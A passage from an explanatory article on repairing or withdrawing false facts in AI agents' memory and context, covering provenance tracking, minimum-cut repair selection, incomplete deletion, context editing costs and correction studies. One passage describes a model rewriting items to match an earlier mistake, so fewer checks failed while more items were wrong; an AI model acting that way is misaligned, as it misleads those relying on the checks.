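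- An entry with negative worth gets a pipe to the end, with a capacity equal to the shortfall. The capacities are 0.4 for note 2 and 0.5 for the summary.
- Each entry gets a pipe of practically unlimited capacity to every entry it needs, so one runs from the summary to the plan and another from the plan to note 2.

A cut divides the entries between the start's side and the end's side. Its size is the total capacity of the pipes that run from the first side to the second. MemoRepair repairs the entries on the start's side of the smallest cut. That cut can never separate the plan from note 2, because it would have to cross a pipe with unlimited capacity.

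| Entries to repair | Pipes in the cut | Size of the cut | Total worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | start to plan | 2.4 | 0 |
| Note 2 | start to plan, note 2 to end | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Note 2 and plan | note 2 to end | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| All three | note 2 to end, summary to end | 0.9 | 1.5 |

In every row, the total worth is 2.4 minus the size of the cut, so the smallest cut gives the best set. The 2.4 is what the developer would gain if every worthwhile repair had no prerequisites. The size of the cut is what she loses from that, either by giving up a worthwhile repair or by making a poor one.

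A simpler rule that ranks repairs by value per unit of cost could reject note 2 and never reach the plan. Zhao and colleagues tested such a rule, and in all six settings it restored fewer entries than the minimum cut and cost more. Both methods need sensible values, which seem hard to supply because the developer has to estimate how useful a new plan will be before she knows what it contains.

### How much MemoRepair restored

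Zhao and colleagues ran MemoRepair on records from two benchmarks, ToolBench (agents calling software tools) and MemoryArena (agents with long-term memories). They also ran the six existing memory systems mentioned earlier on the same records. Those systems left between 69.8% (Zep/Graphiti, after deletions on ToolBench) and 94.3% (O-Mem, after migrations on MemoryArena) of affected entries in use. Between 92.4% and 99.7% of the agents' later actions used invalid information.

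Both figures were zero with MemoRepair. Complete provenance guarantees this result, because MemoRepair withdraws everything reachable from a false source. Deleting all the affected entries also reduces both figures to zero. The guarantee fails when provenance is incomplete, as the test with missing edges showed.

The table shows what share of repairable entries passed validation and returned to use after MemoRepair repaired them. It also shows how much work the repairs took, relative to attempting every possible repair.

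| Benchmark and event | Restored by attempting every repair | Restored by MemoRepair | MemoRepair's relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench, deletion | 24.6% | 22.4% | 0.61 |
| ToolBench, correction | 48.8% | 45.1% | 0.57 |
| ToolBench, migration | 38.7% | 36.5% | 0.66 |
| MemoryArena, deletion | 5.5% | 5.1% | 0.62 |
| MemoryArena, correction | 35.6% | 33.1% | 0.76 |
| MemoryArena, migration | 18.4% | 17.0% | 0.64 |

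MemoRepair restored 91% to 94% of what attempting every repair would restore, at 57% to 76% of the cost. These percentages exclude entries that MemoRepair had already marked as beyond repair. After a deletion on MemoryArena, even attempting every repair restored only about one entry in eighteen, mainly because most of the others needed the deleted source. Repair therefore seems most useful when the developer has a correct fact to replace the false one.

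The paper's task score might appear to show that agents performed better after repairs, but Zhao and colleagues calculated it from a formula and didn't measure task success. For a task that uses A affected entries, of which U have no valid replacement and L are still in use in their old form, the score is:

s = 1 − (U + L/2) / A

On ToolBench deletions, this gave a loss of 2.78 points for doing nothing, 1.96 for deleting everything and 1.60 for MemoRepair. The formula automatically scores repair better than deletion, since each restored entry reduces U. The published scores also don't quite fit the formula. With no action, U and L both equal A, so the loss should be exactly 1.5 times the loss from deleting everything, but the reported ratios range from 1.08 to 1.42. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though the tasks may have used different entries under each policy.

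Skills in a model's weights need to be repaired separately from stored entries. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a small add-on to a model's weights that ToolBench's developers had trained on tool-use examples. Repairing only the stored entries raised suppression of the withdrawn material in the model's behaviour only from 8.7% to 12.5%. Further training of the weights alone raised suppression to 85.7%, but 83.4% of actions still used invalid information because the old entries were still in the store. Doing both raised suppression to 86.4% and reduced the share of actions using invalid information to 0%. Zhao and colleagues caution that such training isn't exact erasure.

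### Repairs that introduce new errors

A model that rewrites an entry can damage it or its neighbours. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on six invented workspaces, each with four linked projects. Two changes to the sources in each workspace made some plans and records out of date. The model could edit everything in one condition, while in the other an index of dependencies limited it to the items that a change might affect. After the second change, code counted the items that no longer agreed with the sources and rules.

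When DeepSeek Flash could edit everything and then review its own work, 18.8% of the items were wrong at the end, compared with 5.6% when the index limited its edits. With full access, the review did harm, because a single pass without it left only 12.8% wrong. GLM-5.3-Flash made no mistakes with full access, but it left 2.8% of the items wrong with the index and self-review. The index contained 414 of the 426 dependencies it needed. The 12 missing dependencies were all in one workspace, and without them two outdated items fell outside the part the model could edit. Limiting a repair to the affected entries thus protects the other entries from a model that makes mistakes, but if links are missing, it can also prevent a more accurate model from correcting outdated entries.

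The worst repairs made an entry agree with an earlier mistake. Suppose the model misreads the compatibility table and rewrites note 2 to state that version 3 needs Python 3.9. A new plan to move production to Python 3.9 would then pass a check against the note, and the agent would have two wrong entries. In one workspace, DeepSeek similarly adjusted a product's packaging to match an incorrect version of the product. Failed checks fell from three to two, while wrong items rose from four to six.

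The remedy is to accept a repaired entry only if everything it rests on has also passed. Lin and colleagues applied several acceptance rules to 130 repairs that DeepSeek had proposed:

- Accepting every proposal introduced new errors in 13 cases.
- Checking each item against the entries directly behind it introduced new errors in 5 cases.
- Requiring everything further back to be valid too introduced none, and 67 of the repairs improved the memory.
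- Accepting a proposal only if every item in it passed also introduced none, but only 48 of the repairs improved the memory.

MemoRepair essentially follows the third rule when it keeps the dependents of a failed repair withdrawn. With GLM, a more accurate model, the rule blocked some correct updates even though none of GLM's 114 proposals introduced new errors.

All of this relied on exact rules that code could check. Most research notes have no such rules, and MemoRepair's tests suggest that partial checks aren't enough. Checking only an entry's format let through 88.6% of the bad repairs, and checking only its performance on tasks let through 29.8%. The full set of checks let none through, but that may be only because Zhao and colleagues used the full set to decide which repairs were bad.

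A correct repair may not last either. *KEEPER* (2026) examines a run in which an agent corrected its record of which room it was in and later got it wrong again. This is only one example, but it is a reason to recheck a repaired entry after the agent has rewritten its memory a few times.

### Copies that survive a deletion

Developers often delete only the original record. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026). They planted random codes in conversations, let a memory system summarize the key facts, and then tried to extract the codes from the agent. With Gemma 3 12B, they recovered 21% of the codes whether they deleted nothing or only the original text. With GPT-4o-mini, they recovered 20% when they deleted nothing and 22% when they deleted only the original text. Deleting the original made no real difference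 because the summaries still contained the codes they recovered.

Three other methods reduced recovery to zero: summarizing the cleaned conversation again, removing the affected text from both the originals and the summaries, and replacing the code everywhere with a redaction mark. The deletion test used just 50 conversation histories and counted only exact copies of the codes. A claim about compatibility is harder to find and remove once a summary has reworded it.

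A database can also report that a deletion succeeded before every derived copy is gone. In *Transitive Multi-Hop Erasure with Proof of Absence in a Derived-Store Agent Memory*, a self-published design without experiments, Bering points out that a database's built-in cascading deletion reaches records directly tied to the original but not other stores built from them. Bering proposes following recorded derivation links into every store, then running a query to check that nothing remains. This resembles OpenClaw's purge of indexes and backups. Even if the query finds nothing, a copy whose link is missing may remain.

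Deleting every derived copy of a fact may still leave enough evidence to work it out. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long simulated conversations. For each secret, one message states it and about eight others imply it in various combinations. In one case, a user wants the assistant to forget that their company hired a firm owned by the finance chief's wife, but separate messages mention the contract, the firm's owner, her husband and his job. A combination of messages that is enough to reveal the secret is called a support set. Each secret has about 16 support sets, and a deletion succeeds only if it removes at least one message from every set. On average, deleting three well-chosen messages is enough.

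After Zhang and colleagues deleted the message that stated each secret, along with everything derived from it, models could still work out 85% to 99% of the secrets from the remaining evidence. The researchers then had a model choose ten more messages to delete, out of twenty returned by a search. Models could still work out 39% to 76% of the secrets, mainly because the search had found only about half of the relevant messages.

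After this cleanup, the agents' memory still held evidence that their own search often missed. In the simplest memory system, which stores every message word for word, agents using their own search answered only 8% to 11% of the questions. When the researchers gave the same models the surviving evidence directly, the models answered 41% to 46%. So a developer who deletes the web page, asks about Python 3.8 and gets no answer can't conclude that the fact is gone from memory, because the search may have missed it.

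Independent evidence is a problem when someone wants a true fact erased, but it is usually welcome when the fact is thought to be false, because a claim that other sources support should stay. However, those sources may contain the same copied mistake.

### What to remove from a running session

Withdrawing an entry from memory doesn't affect an agent that has already read it. If the upgrade plan is in the agent's context, the agent can still carry it out, no matter how thoroughly the developer has cleaned the memory store.

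*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that tracks which claims still stand during a conversation. A language model classifies each message, for example as reporting an observation, proposing a hypothesis or revising an earlier claim. Ordinary code then updates a map that records what each claim depends on and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. When the agent produces a new statement, the code starts at that statement's entry in the map and traces back through everything it depends on. The statement passes only if all of those entries are active or resolved.

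To retract a claim, the code follows the links forwards to the end. A single step from the web page would find notes 2 and 3 but miss the plan and the summary. He and colleagues compared the two methods on 64 cases where they already had the correct links. Following a single step found exactly the right claims in 13 cases, and following the links to the end did so in all 64. The search took less than a millionth of a second, even after 2,000 turns. The verifier keeps withdrawn claims on record and only changes their status, so the developer can still see why the agent abandoned them.

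He and colleagues say the search finds exactly the conclusions that lose support, but this is true only if every claim needs all the support in its record. If note 3 is a single record based on both pages, the verifier flags it even though the changelog still supports it. If the agent stated the licence twice, once from each page, the map can hold two records, and the one from the changelog is kept.

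The links also come from a language model. In a scripted debugging conversation, the best model scored 0.91 out of 1 for classifying messages, but 0.83 on the four turns that matter most for retraction, where the status of claims changed.

The map identifies claims, but the developer still has to remove the corresponding text. Her software usually sends the whole context with every call, so it can leave out any part. Built-in features are less selective. Anthropic's context editing clears content by age, so it could remove the config file before the web page. By default, it would also leave note 2 in place.

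| Part of the context | After the withdrawal of the web page |
|---|---|
| Config file, note 1, changelog, note 4 | keep |
| Web page | replace with a short notice that someone has withdrawn it |
| Note 2, plan, first sentence of the summary | remove |
| Note 3, second sentence of the summary | keep, but record only the changelog as support |
| Third sentence of the summary | keep |
| The model's reasoning since it read the page | remove |

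The last row covers text that the map may not include. Between tool calls, the model may have written that Python is no obstacle to the upgrade. Nobody stored that remark as an entry, so it may have no links, but the model could use it to write the same plan again.

### Why the model's own text has to go

Several experiments suggest that a model's earlier replies are a major source of its later errors. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traced 70% to 90% of the errors in multi-turn conversations to mistakes carried over from earlier responses. According to *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026), each reply contains the model's interpretation of the task at that point, and an outdated interpretation can keep misleading the model after the user has given enough information to correct it.

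Removing a model's earlier replies from the conversation helps. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models that saw their own earlier replies with models that saw the same conversation without them. In 34 combinations of model and task, only the version without the replies succeeded, and in 5, only the version with them did. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested whether a shorter context could explain such gains by replacing GPT-5.2's earlier replies with neutral text of the same length. It concluded that the problem came more from the content of the replies than from their length.

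These studies removed all of the model's replies, which in a long agent session would also delete many correct notes. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) aims to rank earlier interpretations by how likely they are to have caused the error and remove only the most likely ones. With a provenance record, a reasonable middle course is to keep the notes that still have support and drop the unrecorded reasoning around them, which the agent can reconstruct from the sources if needed.

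### The cost of editing the context

Editing the middle of a long context makes the next call more expensive. Providers can cache the work a model has done on the beginning of a prompt so that the next call doesn't repeat it. But the model's internal representation of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so once the developer removes the web page, the cached work is valid only up to the point where the page began.

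Suppose the context has 60,000 tokens. The config file and note 1 fill the first 10,000, the web page takes up the next 8,000, and the other text to remove adds up to 2,000. Removing the page and the other text leaves 50,000 tokens, and the model has to process all but the first 10,000 again. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the next call costs as much as 41,000 new tokens, compared with 6,000 if the developer had changed nothing.

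The developer pays the extra cost only once. Later calls cost slightly less than before because the context is shorter, although on these figures it would take 35 calls to recover the extra cost. Removing a page soon after the agent has read it costs very little, because there is little text after it to reprocess. Making all the removals in a single edit also keeps the cost down, because the model then reprocesses the text only once.

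Adding a correction at the end of the context avoids this problem because everything before it stays the same. But the model can still read the false claim and everything it wrote because of that claim.

### Does the agent behave differently afterwards?

Corrections added at the end of the context often only partly work. In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests and then clarified the requests. In their opening example, a user asks for a memo for a "review", and the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. When the user explains that it is an engineering postmortem, the assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone of a board presentation.

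Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first, although it had the same information by the end. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the order of the information alone could explain some of the difference. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as common in code as in prose, probably because an early assumption can determine the structure of a whole program. Explicitly rolling back the earlier interpretation reduced these traces. One of the two models also judged the answers. Both models are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

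A test of the verifier gives some evidence that tracking withdrawn claims improves answers. He and colleagues compared it with an ordinary search of the conversation, using a benchmark of long conversations. When a question depended on something that the conversation had later revised, average scores were 0.249 with the verifier and 0.202 with the search. When nothing had changed, they were 0.347 and 0.353. The verifier helped where it should, but only slightly, and scores were low with both methods. It chose which passages the model saw and listed the retracted claims, so the comparison didn't test removing text from an agent's context in the middle of a task.

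Deleting a false claim can't help if the model would produce it anyway. *Not One Belief* (2026) used 81 trivia questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had answered wrongly twice in a row. Starting a new chat with only the original question corrected none of the answers, which is unsurprising because the model had made these mistakes before the conversation contained anything misleading. Giving the model the right answer corrected between 75% and 95%, depending on the wording. An agent could likewise write note 2 again after it is deleted, based on what it learned in training.

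The developer should therefore replace the false fact with the correct one, if she knows it. Otherwise, the notice that replaces the web page should list compatibility as an open question and tell the agent to check it. Simply inviting the agent to express doubt would suppress too many correct answers. When the researchers told Qwen that it could decline to answer, it declined 94% of the questions it had been getting wrong, but also 62% of those it had been getting right.

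She can then test the edited session by running the agent several times from the point where it wrote the plan, with its tools disconnected from production. If it still decides to upgrade without checking the Python version, either some text that depended on the page is still in the context or the model is relying on its training. If the agent has already upgraded the servers, someone has to correct that separately, because editing its memory or context doesn't undo its actions.
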